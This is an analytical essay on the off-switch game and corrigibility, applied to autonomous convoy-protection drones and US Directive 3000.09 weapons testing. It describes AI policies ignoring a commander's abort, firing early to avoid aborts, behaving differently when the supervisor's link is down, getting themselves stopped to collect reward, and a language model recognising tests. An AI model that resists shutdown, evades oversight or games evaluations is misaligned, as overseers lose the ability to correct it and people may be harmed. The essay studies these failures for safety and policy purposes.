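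*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes this for one human and one robot. The robot's objective is to maximize value for the human, but it has only an estimate of $U$, the worth of a possible action to her. $U$ is negative if the action would do harm. The robot moves first, and the human can then press its off switch unless the robot has already acted.

| Robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human lets it proceed |
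|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | $U$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

If the human knows $U$ and always picks the better outcome, she stops the harmful actions and allows the rest. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

This is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. So the robot has a reason to leave the switch working and no reason to press it itself.

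The gain from asking first shrinks quickly as the robot becomes surer. Neth (2025) illustrates this in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* with a software assistant that may book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. If the hotel's worth to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking at once averages 10 points and asking first averages 18. If the range is −10 to 90, so that the assistant is 90% sure she wants the hotel, booking at once averages 40 and asking first averages 40.5, a gain of only half a point.

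### Aborts that may be mistakes

That half point matters because people make mistakes. Suppose Alice's answer is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. When she wants the hotel it is worth 45 on average, and when she doesn't it is worth −5, so asking first averages

$$0.9\,(1-\varepsilon)\times 45 \;+\; 0.1\,\varepsilon\times(-5) \;=\; 40.5 - 41\varepsilon$$

Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%, this is below 40 and the assistant does better by booking without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proved the limiting case, that a robot certain of $U$ has no reason to wait unless the human never errs. In their example, a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

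A commander is not a toddler, but she may send an abort in a hurry and with a poor view of the road. Take invented rates at which aborts follow 5% of the engagements she wants and 90% of those she doesn't. By Bayes' rule, an abort divides the odds that she wants the engagement by 18:

$$\frac{P(\text{wanted} \mid \text{abort})}{P(\text{unwanted} \mid \text{abort})} = \frac{0.05}{0.90} \times \frac{P(\text{wanted})}{P(\text{unwanted})}$$

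With equal stakes, a wanted engagement scores 1, an unwanted one scores −1, and stopping scores 0. The last two columns give the policy's own estimate of the average score per engagement.

| Probability wanted, before an abort | After an abort | Average if it always obeys | Average if it never obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18% | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 51% | 0.898 | 0.900 |
| 99% | 85% | 0.94 | 0.98 |

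A policy with a starting estimate of 80% stops. The other two continue, although the choice is almost a tie at 95% because the threshold is about 94.7%.

The confidence above which the policy ignores an abort changes when the stakes are unequal. If an unwanted engagement scores −10, a policy that is 99% sure of the intent also stops, and only one that is more than about 99.4% sure continues. A developer could therefore give aborts more weight by penalizing mistaken engagements heavily. However, officers' comparisons poorly convey how much worse one outcome is than another, so the intent model may not learn the ratio unless officers are asked about it separately.

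Neth distinguishes an abort that the policy receives but can disregard from one that binds it, while the original game treats the two as the same. Receiving an abort it can disregard never lowers the expected score of a policy that updates correctly. The policy at 99% therefore has no incentive to block the commander's message, but it also has no incentive to obey it. If the abort is binding, the same policy loses 0.04 points per engagement by its own estimate, which gives it an incentive to favor situations in which no abort comes.

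If the policy at 99% has the correct estimate, 85% of the aborts it receives are mistakes, and a commander with full knowledge would want it to continue. But Neth points out that the case for continuing then depends on the starting estimate, which is presumably as hard to specify as the reward was. The off-switch game was attractive because the human could correct the robot even if its designers had got such details wrong.

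Even the claim that hearing an abort never does harm holds only if the software maximizes expected score and is certain to update by Bayes' rule, which takes too much computation to do exactly in large problems. Decision rules that give extra weight to the worst outcomes can also favour avoiding information, because it might mislead. A developer who adopts worst-case caution to handle ambiguous orders may therefore weaken the software's reason to listen to the person who gave them.

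### A fixed score does not update

So far the policy has had an estimate that an abort can change, but ordinary training doesn't supply one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that software maximizing its expected reward can ignore any uncertainty about that reward unless it can learn more about it while acting. A policy that only maximizes an intent model's fixed score learns nothing from an abort, because the score for destroying a vehicle is the same before and after the message arrives. The policy treats the commander's decision as a chance event. If she lets a fraction $p$ of engagements proceed, an engagement that the model scores at $U > 0$ is worth $pU$ if the policy waits for her decision and $U$ if it doesn't.

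The exception is a score that accounts for the abort, as it would if the officers had preferred nights on which drones obeyed one. Ignoring an abort then lowers the score but doesn't change the policy's estimate of what the officers want, so a target that scores high enough can outweigh the penalty.

Trainers could instead build the off-switch game into the simulator. They would keep several intent models that fit the officers' answers, draw one at random each night as the commander's true intent, and have a simulated commander abort according to it. In the convoy road example, suppose the harm model and the firing model are each drawn half the time. A shot near the town that lets the convoy through and hurts nobody scores 2 under the harm model and −1 under the firing model, while keeping the convoy back scores 0. A policy that always fires averages 0.5, and one that fires unless the commander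 aborts averages 1. Training now rewards obedience because the abort carries information about the commander's intent.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports this approach. It proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. The paper also advises against learned models that ignore uncertainty. Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that an ordinary maximizer has no such uncertainty unless its designers build it in. However, this is a single-author preprint revised through rounds of review by language models, so the argument of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is the better support.

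In the off-switch game, the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what it doesn't know, so a developer can't simply make the policy as uncertain as possible. Exaggerating the uncertainty gives the robot more reason to wait but makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

### Overrated engagements

The earlier experiments suggest that training will tend to make a policy too sure of the commander's intent. Optimizing a learned score moves behaviour toward cases that the score overrates. If the same intent models also estimate whether the commander wants an engagement, that estimate will be too high in those cases, and the policy will give an abort too little weight. The experiments contained no aborts, so this is an inference from their results on overoptimization.

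Suppose training has led the drones to favor a kind of engagement that they rate as 99% likely to be wanted, when the commander wants only 60% of these engagements. Out of 1,000, she aborts 30 of the 600 she wants and 360 of the 400 she doesn't.

| | By the policy's estimate | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements aborted | 59 | 390 |
| Share of aborted engagements that she wants | 85% | 8% |
| Total score if the drones always obey | 940 | 530 |
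| Total score if they never obey | 980 | 200 |

The policy estimates that continuing will gain 40 points, but it actually loses 330. A policy with a fixed score would also continue, without making any estimate.

The first row suggests an easy way to check the software's estimate without knowing the true score. If the software predicted that commanders would abort 6% of a kind of engagement and they abort 39%, the estimate is almost certainly wrong. The check requires real commanders, because a simulated commander that aborts according to the same intent model shares its errors, so the two rates would agree.

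### Errors that an abort cannot reach

An abort can correct an estimate only if the software treats the abort as relevant to it. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what happens when a programming error breaks that connection. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which software learns a person's goals from what she does.)

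In Carey's game, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth 2 points in one case and −50 in the other. The cases are equally likely, and only the human knows which one holds. In 10% of runs, a sign error makes the system score the bad case at 54. The faulty system then takes the risky action whatever the human tells it, since both 2 and 54 are more than 1. In 5% of all runs, it does this in the bad case, which lowers the average by 2.5 points. No run can earn more than 2 points, so the average is negative whatever the human does. Adding a shutdown option worth 0 doesn't help, because the faulty system also rates continuing above 0.

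The faulty system ignores the instruction because stopping is no better under any possibility it considers, not because it is certain about the case. It may still update perfectly on what the human tells it. A set of intent models has the same weakness if they all omit injuries the cameras miss. If someone in the town telephones the commander about such injuries and she aborts, no model in the set scores the engagement lower, so the policy has to treat her abort as a mistake or as being about something else.

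The software can also underestimate how informative aborts are. If it assumes that aborts follow 10% of unwanted engagements instead of 90%, an abort lowers an 80% estimate that the engagement is wanted only to 67%. With equal stakes, even a policy that started at 80% then continues the engagement.

A correct reward is not enough either when the human and the AI know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code to delete a user's files. The user knows whether her operating system is old or new, and the assistant knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

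| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| User has the old system | 3 | −5 |
| User has the new system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user does best by refusing on the old system and agreeing on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code, the average payoff is 1.75. The best arrangement bypasses the user half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's goal.

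Garber and colleagues also prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, or if it can send her its whole observation. A drone over the convoy road can see a vehicle that the commander can't, while she may know from the radio that a friendly patrol is out. Sending her all its footage would restore the reason to defer, if the link could carry it. Giving her only some of the missing information may not, since in some of their examples the assistant defers less often when the human is better informed or when a limited message is allowed. The shared score rises in those examples, but a higher score is an improvement only if the score rewards the right outcomes.

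*Human Control* (2023) states four conditions that together guarantee proper shutdown in a system of this kind. Two of them are that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the system knows what the human observed. A 5% rate of mistaken aborts violates the first and the telephone call violates the second, so the drones might still obey an abort but are not guaranteed to.

### Putting the abort outside the reward

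The obvious alternative is to make an abort independent of the policy's judgement. Carey argues for a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that detects the shutdown command and overrides whatever the rest of the system was about to do. In his game, this lets the human average 0.9 points by ordering the safe action, which earns 1 point if the system works, and shutting the system down if it doesn't. For a weapon, this seems clearly better than relying on the policy's uncertainty, because the module works even when the intent model is wrong, which is when the commander is most likely to need it.

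The module controls what happens after an abort arrives, but training still shapes what the policy does before then. Carey found that if the faulty system has a route around the states where shutdown is possible, it again has an incentive to take that route. Drones on the convoy road can similarly avoid aborts by firing sooner. Suppose each completed engagement earns a point, and aborts stop 10% of the engagements in which the drones wait before firing. Firing at once then earns more, unless waiting improves the chance of a hit by more than 11%. Engineers can remove this advantage by making the module enforce a minimum delay before firing, although some delays will let real attackers through.

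Another approach is to make the policy indifferent to being stopped by giving it extra reward when it is interrupted. If the extra reward is too large, the policy has an incentive to get itself stopped. Carey tested an extra reward equal to what the system expected to receive once it reached the point where the human could stop it. The system accepted shutdown if avoiding that point slightly reduced its total reward, but avoided that point if doing so slightly increased the total. In practice, nobody could be sure which case a drone would face.

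Developers can also choose a learning algorithm whose final policy isn't affected by interruptions during training. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the standard definition, due to Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong. A learner is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during training, it ends up with the policy that would get the most reward if it were never interrupted again. Q-learning meets this definition if it explores enough. It rates each action on the assumption that the best-rated action will follow, so an override at the next step doesn't lower the rating of the action before it. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) found that some common algorithms completely ignore a supervisor's changes to their actions, while others try to varying degrees to avoid changes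 that lower the reward. Two weapons with the same reward and the same abort module could therefore behave differently before an abort if their developers chose different algorithms.

A policy trained to be safely interruptible plans as though no abort will come, so it may bring the convoy onto a stretch of road that only continuous fire keeps safe, where an abort would endanger everyone. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which proposes a way to make any goal accept shutdown, repeats three requirements from earlier work: the system should stop when asked, keep the human informed enough to ask when stopping would help, and make sure that stopping causes no harm. The proposal handles the first and leaves the other two to the original goal. In a weapon, that goal is the intent model's score, so those two requirements still depend on the learned reward that the module was supposed to bypass.

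Separate rewards might cover them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can satisfy all the usual requirements for accepting correction in every environment where the system can be switched off and can tamper with its reward. It proposes safety rewards that rank strictly above the task reward, so that the task reward only decides between equally safe options. A developer could rank obeying aborts first, keeping the commander informed second and the convoy third. But a strict ranking never gives up any of a higher goal to gain more of a lower one, so if the first goal is to maximize the probability of never disobeying an abort, a drone can satisfy it perfectly by staying on the ground.

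*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem relative to circumstances, because the right response to a shutdown request may depend on them. For example, diverting a munition seconds before impact could send it into the town. The paper also drops the usual rule that a system must not cause shutdown requests, because it does not assume that encouraging a shutdown is undesirable when the system's actions would lead to catastrophe. Dropping the rule suits a drone that prompts an abort by reporting a doubtful target, but it would suit the drone less well if interruptions were rewarded, because the drone might then report doubt to collect the reward.

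Finally, the module does nothing when no abort arrives. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes one for the absent supervisor, in which the software should behave the same whether or not anyone is watching. If a drone's policy can observe the state of its link, and aborts reduce its reward only while the link is up, training can favour delaying doubtful engagements until the link is down. One remedy the paper suggests is to penalize a policy during training if its actions depend on whether the supervisor is present. But a weapon should probably be more careful when nobody can stop it, and this penalty would discourage that too.

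## US Directive 3000.09 and the testing of weapons against their commander's intentions

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on weapons that select their own targets. Its latest public text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete engagements within a timeframe, an area and other constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing. If the link is down and no abort can arrive, the policy expects the weapon to stop by itself.

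The U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 version mentioned only the timeframe, but it required measures that would "ensure" the result. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called the new wording a softer requirement. The revision therefore widened what has to match the commander's intentions but lowered the certainty required of the department. The softer wording is at least realistic, since no finite number of tests can ensure the result.

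A newer version of the directive may exist, but searches have found no published update. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that.

### What counts as a failure

The directive's clause on commanders' intentions is mostly about when, where and under what constraints a weapon fights. The directive addresses the commander's purpose in its definition of an "unintended engagement", which is force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Developers must reduce such engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still meets its mission objectives. The directive adds that this does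 not mean never engaging targets, so a drone that stays on the ground to be safe would not satisfy it.

The definition covers only force the weapon uses. If attackers come through the town and hurt people while the drones hold their fire, no unintended engagement has occurred. A tester would notice the harm only if someone had listed the townspeople's safety as a mission objective.

The clause also relies on the weapon to detect when it can't act within the commander's intentions. Simple code can check a deadline or a map boundary, but the intent model has to judge whether the commander would want a particular truck destroyed. The policy is least likely to stop and consult the operator about engagements that this model overrates. Developers would do better to give the drones a separate trigger for consulting the operator, such as disagreement among several intent models that fit the same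 judgements, though this also fails if all the models share an error.

### Who has to approve the weapon

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times.

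The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, so a drone like the Bumblebee would probably not need the review. They also cover several kinds of operator-supervised defensive weapons that engage equipment, not people. Drones guarding the convoy would probably need the review if they could fire at people or keep operating after losing their link.

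The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the directive's testing rules. A federal law, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the department to give notice of such waivers. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it has applied the review to specific weapons. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether reviewers have ever examined the reward used to train a weapon.

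The directive doesn't apply to software outside weapon systems. This leaves a gap, because the incentive to steer a commander is strongest in software that writes reports or proposes plans. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department should treat targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring some of this software under the review, though perhaps not a program that only summarises the situation on a road.

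### When the intent model grades the test

The directive requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, and an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". It sets no maximum failure rate and leaves the detailed standards to officials. It also doesn't specify who or what should judge whether a simulated night served the commander's intent. A developer with few officers would be tempted to use the intent model, which can score thousands of nights without them.

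The invented convoy example from the drawer experiment shows the danger when the intent model scored unseen harm slightly above a good night. The table also gives the model's average score as training gets stronger.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Intent model's average score | Good nights | Nights with unseen harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.43 | 20% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 35% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 33% | 67% |
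| 0.05 | 0.88 | 15% | 85% |

The intent model gives its highest grade to the policy that does the most harm. This policy would also pass a test that only counted convoys, because the convoy gets through almost every night. Running a million more nights would make the grade more precise but wouldn't change what it measures.

CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on AI alignment and national security, makes the general point that a system with the wrong objective can look correct in testing and depart from its intended behavior only in use. It contrasts such systems with conventional military software. In 2003, Patriot missile systems shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Incidents like these led to decades of investment in testing, which has worked reasonably well because engineers can trace the rules the software follows. A trained neural network has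 no such rules to trace, so its testers depend much more on observing what it does and judging the result correctly.

### What an independent test needs

The judges should be officers who supplied none of the training comparisons. This prevents one group's leniency from affecting both the training and the test, but officers with the same schooling may still share blind spots. The information the judges receive probably matters more than who they are. In a simulator, they should have the full record of who was hurt and what each drone had detected. In a live exercise, observers could play the townspeople and report what happened to them.

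The scenarios should be new as well. The battalion experiment is a good model because its situation reports described one mission that had become impossible and another that had finished early. Testers can repeat each situation under a different intent, as Leenders and colleagues did with commands.

Testing how a policy interprets an ambiguous order requires two versions of the same scenario, each giving the higher reward to a different reading of the order. For example, "deny the enemy the road" could mean stopping all traffic or only stopping threats to the convoy. Stopping all traffic would earn the higher reward in one version, and stopping only threats would earn it in the other. A policy that picks whichever reading earns more will switch between versions, unlike one that has settled on a meaning. Suppose a policy switches in 20 of 100 such pairs, 17 times toward the higher-reward reading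 and three times away from it. If switches were equally likely in either direction, a split at least that lopsided toward the higher reward would occur only about once in 800 tests. Testers can set up these pairs only if the developer gives them access to the intent model, so even independent testers should have that access.

Finally, testers should compare the reward with human judgement at several stages of training. The developer would save the policy at each stage, and the judges would score a sample of its nights from the full record. Thirty nights per stage would probably be enough to detect the table's rise in harm from 32% to 67%, a gap of nearly three standard errors at that sample size. Detecting the later fall in good nights, from 33% to 15%, would take about a hundred nights per stage. Scoring a hundred nights at each of the four stages, at ten minutes a night, would take about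 67 hours.

### How many runs are enough

That comparison can reveal overoptimization, but showing that dangerous failures are rare takes many more runs. If a weapon fails in a fraction $p$ of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

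| Independent runs | Failures seen | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% |

A force that carried out 10,000 engagements a year could still have 100 failures a year after a test of 300 runs without a failure, or ten after a test of 3,000. Before the test begins, somebody has to decide how many failures a year are acceptable.

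If the 300 runs are 30 repeats of each of ten scenarios, and the scenario largely determines whether the weapon fails, the test contains only about ten independent trials. The weapon might then fail in as many as 26% of scenarios like these.

The formula also holds only if the judges recognise every failure. If they catch only 40% of failures, 300 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of 2.5%. If an intent model scores every unseen injury as a success, no number of clean runs can put an upper limit on how often unseen injuries occur.

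Repeated attempts by the developer further weaken a passing result as evidence. A weapon that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 runs without a failure. If a developer submits 20 versions with that failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. The testers therefore need to know how many versions have already failed, and they should use fresh scenarios each time. Otherwise the developer is optimizing against the test, much as training optimizes against the reward.

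Even a properly independent test covers only conditions like those in its runs. Suppose smoke drifts over the road on one night in a thousand, and the drones fire on the wrong people on half of those nights. A test of 3,000 random nights has a 22% chance of showing no failures. An enemy who discovers the weakness can make smoke every night, which raises the failure rate to 50%. Testers need to combine random sampling with a deliberate search by people whose job is to make the drones fail.

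Some systems may also behave differently because they recognise a test. CNAS reports that on some evaluations, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated over 80% of the time that somebody might be testing it, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. This is most relevant to planning software built on a language model. A flight policy may behave differently in a test without recognising it, because it may respond to differences between simulated and real images.

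### RAND's assessment and newer guidance

In *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024) examined reinforcement learning for high-level military command. They did not find a solution to all the problems that a broad application would probably face. The US Department of Defense has few specialists and struggles to keep them, and it may be able to supply training data only for narrow uses. The researchers recommended starting with smaller problems.

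Their point about trust applies to learned rewards too. They expect reinforcement learning to be limited to processes that people already carry out, because a policy's decisions are hard to understand and people can't reasonably evaluate larger processes. Leike and colleagues had hoped that people could train systems to do things people can't do themselves, as long as people could judge the outcomes. Officers can probably judge the outcome of a single convoy night with a full record, but over a whole campaign they may be no better than the intent model at identifying which decisions served the commander's purpose.

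Newer guidance is not yet final. The White House memorandum gave the department and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing AI. White House officials will review the methods before any are published, and some may be classified.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, effective since 8 September 2026, that requires software teams using AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. The instruction applies to software generally and does not set a standard for weapons tests, but the same kind of record would let a reviewer check whether developers used the same intent model to train a policy and to grade it.

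### Weapons that keep learning

A test result describes the version the testers ran. After a weapon's initial operational tests, the directive requires further testing of changes to confirm that critical safety features still work, and more tests for each new operating state. It also requires a new senior review if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ enough to fall outside the earlier approval.

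These rules are easier to apply to software with a fixed list of modes. If a drone has only "patrol" and "engage" modes, engineers can see when somebody adds a third. Retraining a neural network can change what it does in thousands of situations without adding a mode. The designers may call the algorithm unchanged because the code is the same and only the learned weights differ. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that this would be a mistake, because more capable policies trained on the same reward sometimes earned less true reward. Refitting the intent model can change a policy just as much, so reviewers should treat it as a change to the weapon.

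A weapon that learns during operations is even harder to test, because testers never see the updated version that is used in combat. An enemy could also manipulate what it learns, for example by sending harmless trucks down a road every night for a week to teach it to ignore them, then sending an armed one on the eighth night. The directive has no separate rule for such weapons, but its requirement to test changes seems hard to reconcile with updates that nobody checks.

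The alternative is to freeze the policy in the field, retrain it at a base and test each new version before release. Reviewing 3,000 nights at ten minutes each takes 500 hours, so weekly updates would occupy twelve or thirteen officers full-time. Testers could save time by running the old and new versions on the same simulated nights and reviewing only those where the shots or outcomes differ. If 5% of the nights differ, the review takes 25 hours. The saving may be much smaller in practice, because a slight turn early in a flight can change the rest of it.

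The directive also requires developers to show, before fielding a weapon, that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. But developers can't fix a learned reward by simply editing a formula, and a quick patch that skips the repeat test may introduce another fault.

All of this depends on somebody monitoring the weapon after deployment, which the directive also requires. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials from ten military AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The sample is small, not all the projects are weapons and some are at an early stage, so the answers don't establish that anyone broke the directive.

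### Faster fielding or stricter limits

The White House memorandum argues for speed on the grounds that competitors are fielding autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight, while "undue bureaucracy" has slowed American forces. It also expects AI to allow precise operations that harm fewer civilians, in which case delay would also put civilians at risk. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, revised US targeting doctrine warns that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

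The department is now organising around this view. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new four-star command for unmanned systems is due to start operating by 1 October 2027.

The argument is strongest for defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September 2026 that tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. Officials can grant interim approval when tests point to low or manageable risk, and services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. This seems reasonable for these systems, because waiting can get people killed and a mistaken shot often destroys only a drone. It would be riskier for the convoy drones, especially if officials didn't count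 retraining as a material change.

In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) argued against shortening tests and reviews. Hastily fielded weapons could kill American troops or civilians in allied countries, and those countries might then withdraw permission to use their bases or airspace. An adversary would have a reason to provoke such incidents. If he is right, testers have another reason to search for failures that an enemy could trigger, because an average failure rate would not reveal them.

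The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Senate bill with detailed rules for autonomous weapons and a House version that would leave more to the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants transparent reviews, limited use of waivers, and both a national law and an international treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of countries are calling for regulation or a ban on ethical grounds.

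Much of this dispute is about how many officials have to approve a weapon and how quickly. The checks that a learned reward most needs take relatively little time. Fully reviewing thirty nights at each of four stages would take about 20 hours of officers' time, so even a force in a hurry could find out whether its intent model was rewarding harm. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a thousand would take far longer, and there the force has to weigh the case for speed against the harm a single failure would do.
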